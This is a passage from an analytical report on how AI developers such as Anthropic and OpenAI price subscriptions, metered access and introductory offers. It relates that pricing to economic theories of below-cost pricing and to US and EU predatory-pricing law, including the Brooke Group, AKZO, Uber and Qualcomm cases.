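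OpenAI then became more generous. It can reset the weekly meter for every subscriber at once, and Codex Resets' *Usage Limit Reset Tracker* had counted 35 resets by mid-July, some of them to celebrate reaching seven, eight and nine million active users. Woolf counted six in two weeks. They usually came when he had at least half his allowance left, so each gave him at most half a week of extra use. At June's limits and a quarter of the metered price, that is up to about $110 of inference for a customer who pays $100 a month. He suspects OpenAI wanted to stop heavy users from trying a rival's product when their allowance ran out, though he admits this view is cynical.

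The resets appear to have worked. Megalaa and colleagues credit them with part of the recent growth of Codex and say they forced Anthropic to abandon planned cuts to its own limits several times. But OpenAI later halved the $200 plan, then told users in November that its meter had been undercounting some requests to its GPT-6.2 models. Gupta (2026) notes in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that customers now reach their limits sooner for the same fee, and that OpenAI gave no figures.

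### Free users and advertising

Willison reports that in February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but 50 million paying consumer subscribers, or about 17 free users for each subscriber. If every subscriber paid $20 a month and cost nothing to serve, the fees would provide about $1.18 a month for each free user. The real amount is smaller because subscribers also cost money to serve.

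OpenAI has begun testing advertisements for free users and for subscribers to its cheaper Go plan. Advertisers pay for access to users, as they do with television or search engines, so a developer can profit from a free plan if the advertisements shown to an average user earn more than the answers cost. Advertising also brings in revenue while the user is still on the free plan, whereas a developer that hopes to sell subscriptions has to wait for users to subscribe.

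Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl campaign that Claude would stay free of advertisements, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, finds no advertising business in the prospectus. Anthropic can therefore recover the cost of serving free users only if they subscribe or bring Claude into their workplaces.

### One-dollar offers and cloud credits

In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency, a deal open to 2.4 million workers. Within days Anthropic offered the same price to all three branches of government, or about 3 million potential users. These are the clearest introductory prices in the industry, and they were below any measure of cost. If a government employee used as much as the average Enterprise user who does not write code, serving that employee would cost up to $19 a month at a quarter of the metered price, so the $1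 fee would not have covered even one user.

*The AI Land Grab*, an essay published as the offers appeared, interprets them as a bet on switching costs. Once staff have built their routines around one model, the agency may accept a much higher price rather than switch. The essay compares this to giving law students free legal research software, which they later ask for at work. On this account, the offers' success depends on what agencies agree to pay at renewal, not on the initial dollar.

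Cloud credits also let start-ups use AI models for little or nothing. Large cloud companies give start-ups these credits to spend on their services, which can include AI models that the cloud companies resell. If the cloud company pays the developer as usual, the cloud company, rather than the developer, bears the cost of the discount as a marketing expense.

### The move to metered billing

Anthropic and OpenAI moved large customers from flat rates to metered pricing but kept flat rates for individuals. In August 2025, Anthropic sold Enterprise seats that included enough usage for a typical working day. It later switched to charging $20 a seat plus metered rates, and existing customers moved over as they renewed. A company spokesperson dated the switch to November 2025. OpenAI tied Codex charges to token use in April 2026. Willison concludes that large companies now pay both developers the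 full metered price.

Palazzolo, in *Rising AI Costs Are Becoming a Problem For Even Investors*, describes a venture capital fund that gave five employees metered Claude accounts and ended up paying more than $1,000 a day for each. SemiAnalysis interviewed more than 50 business customers and found that budgets had become normal, ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Some companies had switched staff to cheaper models. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects billing by use to replace subscriptions entirely. Roy says that such billing suits the provider and hurts heavy users. This follows from the break-even formula, because doubling use doubles the developer's profit from a metered customer but only raises its costs for a subscriber.

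### Marketing expense or sale below cost

Megalaa and colleagues argue that even heavily discounted subscriptions can make sense as marketing. A programmer who learns Claude Code on a cheap personal plan may persuade an employer to buy it at the metered rate. PitchBook is more critical, describing the cheapest offers as loss-making moves in a price war fought with borrowed money. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) considers it clear that inference as a whole has a positive gross margin, but providers could still lose money on the heaviest subscribers.

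A plan sold below variable cost can still pay for itself as marketing if it brings in enough metered sales. If usage costs Anthropic a quarter of the metered price, a subscriber who exhausts the $200 Claude plan at June's limits costs it $2,000 a month, a loss of $1,800. Anthropic would then keep 75 cents of each metered dollar, so to pay for itself the subscription must bring in $2,400 a month of metered sales that Anthropic would not otherwise have made. One account like those at the venture fund would cover this in three days, but an office worker who spends $75 a month would not cover it. For a user like Willison, whose $100 Claude plan loses Anthropic about $200, the required sales are about $270 a month.

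Prices in 2026 fit the marketing account fairly well, since individuals, who choose their own tools, get the discount and their employers pay full price. The account explains less well why Anthropic repeatedly tried to cut its limits. A company confident that each heavy subscriber was worth the expense would have little reason to do so, unless it was short of chips. Anthropic gave way in response to OpenAI's resets, which suggests that competition determines how much a subscriber gets for $200 at least as much as any calculation of future sales does.

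WhatAnthropic's motive is, its subscription prices are hard for some competitors to match. Cursor sells a coding tool that competes with Claude Code, and in 2025 it was one of Anthropic's largest metered customers. If a company in that position bought Claude at list prices and tried to match the $200 plan, it would have to pay Anthropic up to $8,000 for tokens that Anthropic's own subscribers got for $200. Willison sees this as a reason for Cursor to invest in its own models.

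## Why investors pay for low prices

A company can lose money on a sale and still gain from it if the sale raises later profits. This reasoning could justify free use, heavily used subscriptions and one-dollar introductory offers. Metered prices appear to cover the cost of inference, so they need this justification only if training is counted as part of the cost.

### The pricing rule

A seller with an eye on the future starts from the price that would suit it today and subtracts the present value of what one more sale adds to later profits:

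price = *c* + *m* − *δV*

Here *c* is the cost of serving one more customer, *m* is the mark-up that competition allows, *V* is the later profit that one more sale brings, and *δ* is what a dollar of later profit is worth today. Suppose a subscriber costs $200 a year to serve and the mark-up is $50. Each extra subscriber this year adds $120 to next year's profit, and a dollar of that profit is worth 90 cents today. The best price is $200 + $50 − (0.9 × $120) = $142, which is $58 below cost.

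Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2012), in *The economics of predation*, derived a fuller version of this rule that splits *V* into two parts. The first is the seller's own progress, such as lower costs or a larger customer base, and the second is the benefit of keeping the sale from a rival, multiplied by the probability that the rival would otherwise have made it. For example, if the seller's progress from a sale is worth $80, and losing the sale to the rival would do $60 of harm, a two-in-three chance that the rival would otherwise win it makes *V* equal to $80 + (2/3 × $60) = $120.

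The price falls below cost whenever the future gain from an extra sale, *δV*, is larger than the mark-up, *m*. Close competition shrinks the mark-up, so even a modest future gain can push the price below cost. An independent host of open-weight models also has a small mark-up, but it gains little from an extra sale beyond the payment, so under this rule it would charge roughly what inference costs.

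### Learning by doing

In some industries, each sale makes the next unit cheaper to produce. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, modelled two such firms. The firm with more past sales has lower costs, so it can win the next sale more easily and extend its lead. Both firms therefore have reason to charge very little at the start. Under some conditions, both would have been better off without learning, although society gains from that learning.

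AI developers could learn from use in two ways. Their engineers get better at running models cheaply, though rivals can get many of the same improvements by buying new chips. Developers can also train on what users type and how they react to the answers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic trained on consumers' chats unless the user opted out, but by default they did not train on data from business customers who paid by usage. The discounts do go to consumers, as would be expected if data were a main reason for low prices.

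It is unclear how much this usage data improves a frontier model. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have stayed within months of the frontier, even though they get no data from people who run their open-weight models on other servers. This suggests that usage data helps but isn't decisive.

### Network effects

A product has network effects if each user gains when others adopt it. The gain can be direct, as when telephone users can call more people, or indirect, as when a popular games console attracts more games. *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) models companies that sponsor competing standards and accept early losses in the hope of profiting once their standard wins. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) explains that users join the network they expect to succeed. Their joining makes it succeed, and new companies then find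 it very hard to enter the market.

Chatbots have weak network effects. One person's answers don't improve because a neighbour uses the same model. Popular models may benefit indirectly if software companies build add-ons for them first, but much of that work carries over to other models. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to other software, as an open standard in 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the next year. Such compatibility removes much of the advantage of having more users.

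### Switching costs

If changing supplier is expensive, a company can raise its price after a customer has signed up. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) begins with a model of two identical firms, one customer and two periods. In the second period, the firm that made the first sale can charge its cost plus the customer's switching cost, *s*, because the customer would pay the same total to leave. Competition for this future profit drives the first price down to cost minus *s*, so over both periods the customer pays exactly what the two units cost. Farrell and Klemperer say there is "nothing predatory" about the low first price.

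They extend this to a market with many periods and free entry. If a customer stays in the market each year with probability *r*, new customers pay *c* − *δrs* and existing customers pay *s* more. For the same $200 subscription, with a switching cost of $150, an 80% chance of staying and a dollar next year still worth 90 cents today, the discount is 0.9 × 0.8 × 150 = $108. New customers therefore pay $92 and existing customers pay $242.

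AI customers differ widely in how much they would lose by switching suppliers. An employer that has checked a supplier's security, trained its staff and built software around one model would lose a good deal, while an occasional chatbot user would lose almost nothing. The one-dollar government offers best fit the strategy of charging little to win customers and more once they are established. Ordinary subscriptions fit it less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI charge new and old subscribers the same fee. Farrell and Klemperer show that a single price must compromise between attracting new customers and profiting from existing ones. The company with more existing customers usually sets the higher price, which leaves room for smaller rivals to grow.

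Very low introductory prices may also attract people who leave as soon as the offer ends. The seller then bears the loss without getting the later profit.

### Two-sided markets

Some companies serve two groups that need each other, such as television viewers and advertisers. Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, show that such a company must choose how to divide its total price between the groups as well as how high to set it. In their basic model, the profit of a monopoly platform is

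(price to buyers + price to sellers − cost) × buyers' demand × sellers' demand

The margin on each transaction depends only on the sum of the two prices, but how that sum is split between the two sides affects how many transactions take place. Console makers lose money on players and earn it from game developers, while operating system makers have tended to do the reverse.

Suppose a chatbot costs $3 per user per month to run, and advertisers pay $6 per user per month. If the chatbot charges users $2 a month, 40 people sign up and the monthly profit is (2 + 6 − 3) × 40 = $200. If it is free, 100 people sign up and the profit is (0 + 6 − 3) × 100 = $300. OpenAI's test of advertising could make free ChatGPT this kind of business. Anthropic has no advertisers, and neither company has a second group to charge for its metered access.

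The four explanations lead to different expectations about who gets a low price and how long it lasts.

| Source of future value | Who should get the low price | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Customers whose use teaches the seller most | It rises as the seller runs out of things to learn |
| Network effects | Early users, and developers whose products attract others | It rises once one network has won |
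| Switching costs | New customers | It rises once they depend on the product |
| Two-sided markets | The group that attracts the other group | It can stay low indefinitely |

### Prices meant to remove a rival

All four reasons can apply even if every competitor survives, whereas an exclusionary price pays off only if a rival leaves or becomes weaker. The price level alone may not show whether a price is exclusionary. *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* (Cabral and Riordan, 1997) found that pricing below cost is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of predation.

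Besanko and colleagues simulate an industry in which a firm's unit cost starts at 10 and falls by a quarter each time its experience doubles, to a minimum of about 3.25. The same costs and demand can produce two different outcomes. In one, both firms open at a price of 5.05, about half their cost, and usually both survive. In the other, they open at −34.78, paying customers to buy. Whichever firm gets ahead then charges between 0.08 and 1.24, below even its minimum cost, and a rival that has yet to make a sale has a 22% chance of leaving in each period. After the rival leaves, the winner raises its price. The outcome depends on the firms' expectations. If they believe that a price war can drive a rival out, they cut prices far enough to do so.

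A rival's dependence on outside money gives a rich company another way to remove it. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, start from investors who cannot easily tell whether a firm did badly through bad luck or bad management. To keep managers honest, the investors threaten to stop funding after poor results. A rich competitor can exploit that threat by cutting prices until the results are poor. The price war pays if it costs less than

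(rise in the chance of a bad year) × (fall in the chance of new funding after a bad year) × (gain from the rival's exit)

Suppose a price war raises a rival's chance of a bad year from 30% to 70%. The rival's investors renew its funding 90% of the time after a good year and 30% of the time after a bad one, and its exit would be worth $10 billion to the attacker. The price war is then worth up to 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = $2.4 billion. If investors renewed 70% of the time after a bad year, it would be worth at most $0.8 billion. More patient investors therefore deter price wars, but they give up some control over managers.

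Bolton and Scharfstein argue that giving a firm money without conditions brings back the problem of careless management. They are answering an older objection that a sensible firm would raise enough money in advance to survive a price war, so nobody would start one.

Among AI developers, Google looks most like the rich company in this model, and OpenAI depends heavily on outside finance. Anthropic's position is odder because Google both competes with it and funds it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Conditions like this make a firm vulnerable in the model, since a price war that slowed Anthropic's revenue could cost it the money. But by starting one, Google would also damage its own investment, and Anthropic still had most of its investors' money in mid-2026. Axios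 (2026), in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, expects most institutional investors to spread their money across the large AI companies, which would make it even harder to cut off any one company's funding.

### Venture predation

*Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) argues that a start-up's early investors can profit from below-cost prices before the start-up recoups its losses. Venture capitalists fund those losses while the start-up uses low prices to take customers from its rivals and weaken them or drive them out. Once it dominates the market, the early investors and often the founders sell their shares to people who expect monopoly profits, and the early investors keep their gains even if those profits never arrive.

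Below-cost pricing suits venture capital. A fund usually lasts ten years, which leaves about five or six between buying shares and selling them. Most of its investments fail or grow slowly, so one or two very large successes must pay for the rest. Selling below cost can produce rapid growth in that time without a better product. Menlo Ventures, for example, put $20 million into Uber and later sold half its shares for a return of 93 times its investment.

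One objection is that later buyers must keep making the same mistake. If they learn from earlier losses, they will stop paying high prices for such companies, and early investors will have no reason to fund the companies' losses. Wansley and Weinstein reply that the failures look inevitable only in hindsight. A 5% chance of owning a monopoly worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion, even though 19 out of 20 such bets fail. This is a good defence of the buyers' judgement, but it gives up part of the theory, because the buyers are paying a fair price only if some of these companies eventually become monopolies.

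Some of this is also true of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic received 74% of all venture capital invested in February 2026, according to Axios. Early investors have also gained long before any monopoly profit. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion increase in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. Fortune (2026) expected Amazon and Google to be among the biggest winners from a stock-market listing. But early investors in any successful start-up gain this way.

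Wansley and Weinstein use the term predation only for sustained low prices aimed at particular rivals. Anthropic's average price is well above its cost of inference, and no developer has driven the others out. The theory also relies partly on private companies' ability to hide their costs, but because Anthropic is listing its shares, investors can read in its prospectus how much it spends on compute before they buy. OpenAI is a closer match because it is still private and its losses are much larger, though research accounts for most of them.

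### Who supplies the money

Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, most of what it has raised since its founding, according to Parekh. Venture funds and other financial investors profit only if their shares gain value. Cloud companies that invest can also profit from what the developer spends on their services.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports. That is about six dollars of revenue for each dollar Amazon invested. Amazon must build and run data centres to earn that revenue, but at an assumed profit margin of 30% it would make $33 billion, plus any gain on its shares. It could therefore do well even if Anthropic never earned large profits. Amazon also has a reason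 to want low token prices, because customers use more tokens when they are cheaper, which increases demand for compute.

Amazon is one of three cloud companies with such contracts. Anthropic also owes at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, for a total of $276.2 billion across the three, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Payment falls due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, but Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. If it has spare capacity, it therefore has good reason to cut prices until the chips are busy. When demand is strong, the same contracts help its margins. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that compute costs fell from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity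 already under contract.

Suppliers also lend to developers. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes cover rent on Anthropic's chips, and the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, according to Rijo. Rent of $100 financed this way would become a debt of about $154 after five years. Anthropic therefore has more cash to spend now but higher costs later. A supplier can help more directly by charging less for compute, as Microsoft does for OpenAI, according to Axios.

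Outsiders have trouble tallying the deals between AI developers and their partners. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings and counted 18 financial or supply relationships, only four of which both sides disclosed by name.

Large companies such as Google and Meta can instead pay for models out of profits from other businesses. They have no fund with a closing date, so they can wait longer for a return. Wansley and Weinstein point out that stock-market analysts normally question unexplained losses at a public company, but that a company with many divisions may be able to hide them in its combined accounts. Even Google does not rely only on its own profits. In June 2026, it was planning to raise $80 billion for AI.

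### Why give a model away

A company with other businesses may profit most from a model by giving it away. Two products are complements if people use them together, so a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Suppose a customer will pay $100 for an AI service that needs both a model and cloud computing. If the model costs $60, the cloud company can charge at most $40. If the model is free, the cloud company can charge up to $100, or less if it faces competition. Rochet and Tirole describe a similar, earlier result by Parker and Van Alstyne, that a company may profit from entering the market for a complement at a loss because its entry lowers prices there and raises profits in its main business.

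Nvidia gains from free models because people need chips to run them. Meta earns its money from advertising, so cheap models help it indirectly, if they make its apps more attractive or save it from depending on a competitor's model. A free release also limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that is the purpose or a side effect.

Giving away an open-weight model differs from giving away answers because whoever downloads the model pays to run it. Each extra copy costs the developer almost nothing, so a price of zero is close to marginal cost, although it recovers none of the cost of training. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have no large complementary business that would benefit from a free release. They do sell metered access to their own models, so a free release can advertise that service, but independent hosts can take many of the customers it attracts.

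## How competition law tests below-cost pricing

Competition law allows most below-cost sales. American and European courts compare the price with a measure of the seller's own cost and ask whether the seller has market power, meaning enough control of a market to raise prices. An American plaintiff must also show that the seller would probably recoup its losses, but a European authority need not. China has several overlapping rules, one of which applies even to sellers without market power.

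### The American cost test

American courts had long held that a firm could break the law by cutting prices to destroy a rival, but they had no clear way to tell such a cut from ordinary competition. Areeda and Turner's *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act* (1975) proposed a rule based on cost. Under this rule, a price at or above marginal cost is lawful whatever the seller's motive, and a lower price is generally unlawful. An equally efficient rival can match any price above marginal cost without losing money on the extra sale. In practice, courts can use average variable cost instead of marginal cost.

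The rule is lenient toward companies with large fixed costs. A developer that charged slightly more than the cost of inference would comply even if it never recovered the cost of training. A rival with the same costs but less money might not survive at that price.

In *Matsushita Elec. Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how a seller could recover losses from low prices. American television makers accused Japanese manufacturers of conspiring for about two decades to sell sets in the United States at artificially low prices, using high profits at home to cover the losses. The Court treated such losses as an investment that makes sense only if later monopoly profits repay it with interest. Yet after 20 years the two largest sellers were still American, and the Japanese companies would have lost more money as they sold more sets. The Court concluded that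 a claim with so little economic sense behind it needs stronger evidence than usual to reach trial.

It also held that the manufacturers' profits in Japan were not enough to sustain the claim. Those profits might show that the manufacturers could afford the losses, but not that the losses would pay off. By the same reasoning, the profits Google and Meta earn elsewhere do not show that either company has a predatory plan.

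### Brooke Group's two requirements

American courts still apply the two requirements from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, which sold cheap generic cigarettes, accused Brown & Williamson of giving wholesalers rebates that pushed its prices below cost. Liggett alleged that the rebates were meant to pressure it into raising its own prices, which would protect profits on branded cigarettes.

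The plaintiff must first prove that the price was below "an appropriate measure" of the seller's costs. The Court did not resolve lower courts' disagreement over which measure to use, because both companies had accepted average variable cost. A plaintiff could therefore argue that AI prices should cover the cost of training, but many courts start from variable cost.

The plaintiff must then show that the seller was likely to recoup its losses. Under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies, this means a "dangerous probability". The Court divided the inquiry into two steps:

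1. Would the low price have its intended effect on the rival, given how long it lasted, how much it cost and how much money each side had?
2. Would prices then rise far enough above the competitive level, for long enough, to repay the losses with interest?

A claim can fail without a trial if new competitors could enter easily, or if the seller lacks the capacity to serve its rivals' customers and cannot quickly add more. An AI developer without spare chips would have a defence on the second ground.

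Liggett lost because its evidence did not show that recoupment was likely. Brown & Williamson had only 11% to 12% of the cigarette market, so most of the benefit from higher prices would have gone to its competitors. The Court calculated that the industry would have had to earn about $9 in extra profit for Brown & Williamson to recover each dollar it spent on predation.

### Market power under the Sherman Act

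Plaintiffs usually bring these claims under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation and attempts at it. Monopolisation requires existing monopoly power, while an attempt requires predatory conduct, intent to control prices or destroy competition, and a dangerous probability of success. Monopoly power has no fixed market-share threshold, and courts have disagreed about whether shares of 60% to 70% are enough.

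The need for a single monopolist matters for AI because several large developers could survive a price war. *Brooke Group* left open the possibility of recoupment by an oligopoly, a small group of sellers that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. But Liggett had sued under another law, the Robinson-Patman Act, which according to *Antitrust Law* applies to tangible commodities, and access to an AI model is unlikely to qualify as one. The federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has held that Section 2 does not cover oligopolies. A rival suing there would have to argue that one developer alone could raise market prices, or prove that several had agreed to fix them.

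### How the claims against Uber fared

Sidecar, a ride-hailing start-up that closed in December 2015, faced this obstacle when it sued Uber in 2018 under its later name, SC Innovations. It alleged that Uber had sometimes charged passengers less than it paid drivers, intending to raise fares and cut drivers' pay once it dominated the market.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2020) recounts that the judge had dismissed Sidecar's claim against Uber that January. The judge accepted that Sidecar had adequately alleged below-cost prices, but Sidecar had not explained why Lyft, Uber's remaining competitor, could not respond to higher prices by offering more rides. Sidecar's revised complaint alleged that Lyft could not expand because Uber's larger network attracted both drivers and passengers, and that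 Uber had 60% to 75% of the market in each city where it had competed with Sidecar.

The judge let this version proceed in May 2020, assuming for the purpose of the ruling that Sidecar's allegations were true. In August 2021 Sidecar permanently gave up its claims, which Bloomberg Law's *Uber Appears to Settle Last Major Antitrust Challenge by a Rival* (2021) described as an apparent settlement. The court therefore never decided whether Uber's prices had been predatory.

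Flywheel Taxi, a San Francisco cab company, sued Uber in 2016 over what it called Uber's $25 billion "venture capital war chest". A federal judge dismissed its antitrust claims in March 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Dodges Another Antitrust Suit Claiming Predatory Pricing* (2020). In late 2021 the judge threw out most of what remained of the case, and the companies settled confidentially about three weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Resolves San Francisco Cab Company's Predatory Pricing Suit* (2021).

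Other taxi firms sued Uber under California's Unfair Practices Act, which forbids selling below cost for the purpose of injuring competitors or destroying competition. Sandrock and Chang (2017), in *Below-cost Pricing*, explain that plaintiffs under this law do not have to show recoupment and can count more of the seller's costs. In the California Courts' *Uber Technologies Pricing Cases*, the firms alleged that Uber's fares were below average total cost. They lost in 2020 because the Act exempts public utilities. According to Justia's summary of the decision, *Uber Technologies Pricing Cases*, the exemption covers services whose rates fall under the authority of the state's utilities commission, which regulates ride-hailing.

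The commission does not set prices for AI models, so an AI developer would probably not have this defence. A court that counted research and overheads would find that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was far below its costs. A rival would still have to prove that OpenAI set its prices to injure competitors, and showing that it wanted to gain customers would not be enough.

### The European cost zones

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. The standard test for low prices comes from the European Court of Justice's judgment in *AKZO Chemie BV v Commission of the European Communities* (1991). AKZO, a large Dutch chemicals company, and ECS, a small British one, both sold a chemical used to bleach flour and make plastics. The European Commission found that AKZO had threatened ECS in 1979 to keep it out of the plastics business.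 AKZO then offered ECS's flour customers very low prices while charging its own comparable customers up to 60% more.

The Court held that a dominant company's price below average variable cost is abusive, because it saw no reason to charge such a price except to eliminate competitors and raise prices later. A price between average variable cost and average total cost is abusive only if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The Court included these higher prices because they can drive out a company that is just as efficient but has less money, a danger Bolton and Scharfstein had modelled a year earlier. The Court also held that a market share of 50% is normally evidence of dominance.

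In *Tetra Pak II* (1996), a case about drinks cartons, the Court declined to require proof that the seller had a realistic chance of recouping its losses, because it wanted authorities to be able to act while competitors were still at risk. According to CMS's *ECJ clarifies test for predatory pricing*, the Court confirmed in a 2009 case about France Télécom's low prices for high-speed internet access that the Commission did not have to show that recoupment was possible. The Commission may still take the prospect of recoupment into account.

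*Post Danmark I* (2012) protected more price cuts below average total cost. Denmark's postal company had won large customers from a rival that delivered unaddressed mail, and it charged one of them less than average total cost. The Court held that this alone did not make the price abusive when the price still covered the additional cost of the service. An equally efficient rival can usually compete with a price that covers most of the costs attributable to a service.

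### The 2026 guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, combine these judgments into a general method. A dominant company's price is predatory if it is below average variable cost, or if it is below average total cost and part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition. A price above average total cost is never predatory. The Commission can prove a plan with internal emails and presentations, or infer one from the length, scale and targeting of the losses.

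In practice the Commission may use average avoidable cost for the lower line and long-run average incremental cost for the upper one. Several details matter for AI:

- Avoidable cost could include short-term compute bought to serve subscribers.
- When it calculates long-run incremental cost, the Commission may spread earlier spending, such as the cost of a training run, over time.
- The Commission can test products or customers together or separately. It could therefore examine a $200 plan on its own even if the developer's average price is well above the cost of inference.
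- When users pay nothing and advertisers fund the service, the Commission may count the advertising revenue.

If a company sells only one product, long-run incremental cost equals average total cost. A developer with several products could argue that shared research should not count in full toward the cost of any one of them.

Proving dominance remains the main obstacle to a case. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) notes that the Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below a 40% market share. The Commission may also act against a dominant company's predatory prices in a neighbouring market if that market is closely linked to the one it dominates, for example because they share many customers and competitors, and its dominance gives it an advantage in both. Google's position in search could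 make this relevant to Gemini, though the Commission would have to prove the link.

White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* reports that a 2024 draft would have let the Commission presume that predatory pricing and some other practices shut out competitors. The final text is still strict on predatory pricing, because the Commission does not have to examine how much of the market the low price covered once it proves that the price failed the cost test and, where required, that the company had a plan to eliminate competitors. The company can still offer an objective justification. *Competing Too Well* (Abbott, 2026) objects that the guidelines as a whole give the Commission too much room to punish vigorous competition.

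### Qualcomm and Icera

The European case that most resembles a dispute between a frontier developer and a start-up involved Qualcomm and Icera, a young British company that competed with it in chips for connecting devices to 3G networks. Icera complained to the European Commission in June 2009. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU General Court Upholds Qualcomm's Strategic Predation as Abusive in Landmark Ruling* (2024), the Commission found that Qualcomm sold certain chips below cost to two important customers, Huawei and ZTE, between 2009 and 2011 to shut Icera out.

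Qualcomm could stop Icera from gaining a foothold by cutting prices for only two customers, which kept its losses small. The Commission tested prices separately for each chip and customer against long-run average incremental cost, a measure that suits products with high development costs. The EU General Court's *Qualcomm, Inc. v European Commission* (2024) upheld the Commission's finding that Qualcomm intended to eliminate a competitor, and did not require proof that the prices had actually harmed competition.

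The case shows that European law can protect a young technology company against selective price cuts, but the ruling came too late to help Icera. Nvidia bought the company in 2011 and began closing its modem business in 2015. The Commission issued its decision in 2019, and the judgment followed in 2024, 15 years after the complaint. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abuse of a dominant position* (2024) gives the final fine as about €238.7 million, down from €242 million. An AI start-up would need a much faster remedy, since a frontier model may lead the market for only a few months.

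### One price under both systems

The developer in the earlier example spends 0.40 per unit on inference, 0.50 on training its current model and 0.60 on research for the next one. Suppose it has 60% of the market and cuts its price to 0.30 to drive out a start-up.

In Europe, the developer's market share would normally be evidence of dominance, and its price is below average variable cost. The price is therefore predatory unless the developer can justify it.

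In the United States, the price meets the first requirement of *Brooke Group*, but the start-up must also show that the developer would probably recoup its losses. If the developer sells 100 units a year, it loses 10 a year on inference. After two years, with interest at 10%, it has 21 to recover. Suppose the start-up then closes, and the developer charges 1.00 in a market where competition would have kept the price at 0.90. If it sells 80 units a year, it earns an extra 8 a year and must hold the higher price into a fourth year to break even. If a new competitor brought the price back down after a year, the developer would not recoup its losses and the American claim would fail. The European claim would not depend on recoupment.

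Higher prices produce another difference:

| Price per unit | United States, using average variable cost | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Unlawful if recoupment is probable and the developer has or is close to monopoly power | Predatory unless justified |
| 0.60 | Lawful | Predatory if part of a plan to eliminate competition |
| 1.00 | Lawful | Lawful if the upper line is long-run incremental cost (0.90); otherwise it depends on whether there was a plan |

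A developer with 30% of the market would probably avoid liability in both jurisdictions at any of these prices. Metered access today resembles the second or third row more than the first, because average prices appear to cover inference costs. The one-dollar government offers would fall in the first row. A subscription plan could fall in any row, depending on how heavily its subscribers use it.

The two systems also differ on how they treat developers that sell model access to companies such as Cursor and compete with them through their own applications. The European Commission calls it a margin squeeze when a dominant supplier sets its wholesale and retail prices so that such customers cannot operate profitably. The supplier need only be dominant in the wholesale market, which here is access to models. In 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by internet providers against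 Pacific Bell. It held that a supplier with no duty to sell to its competitors is not liable for a squeeze if its retail price is not itself predatory.

### Whether recoupment should be required

The argument for requiring recoupment is that customers keep the savings if a seller loses money and never raises its price. *Brooke Group* calls such unsuccessful predation "a boon to consumers". A rival may fail, but American antitrust law protects competition rather than individual competitors.

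Courts can also mistake a real discount for predation. *Matsushita* warns that such errors discourage companies from cutting prices, and *Brooke Group* adds that competitors could use lawsuits to keep prices high. In the FTC's *Competition Snuffed Out*, a speaker at a US government workshop traces the rule to a belief that too little enforcement is better than too much. Even *AKZO* may be an example of this risk, since Phlips and Moras (1993) argue in *The AKZO Decision* that the Commission's own facts describe active competition.

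Critics reply that predation can be profitable in ways courts overlook. In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued that investors reward online platforms for pursuing growth over profit, and that a platform can recover its losses from other products or from its suppliers. She proposed presuming predation when a dominant platform sells below cost. Buyers would then lose some real bargains, but Khan considered the loss of rivals more harmful over time.

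Wansley and Weinstein argue that investors can profit by selling their shares even if the company never recoups its losses. On the American view, customers still gain from the low prices if the company never recoups. Wansley and Weinstein answer that such pricing also diverts money from real innovation, but a court that looked only at the prices buyers pay would not count that harm.

Scott Hemphill and Philip Weiser, American legal scholars, want courts to keep the *Brooke Group* framework but apply it more realistically. For example, a company that drives out one rival may gain a reputation that deters others, and so recover its losses in markets where it never cut prices. Counting those gains would make recoupment easier to prove without making every below-cost sale illegal. It would also make cases harder to predict, because a court would have to estimate the value of deterring rivals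 that never appeared.

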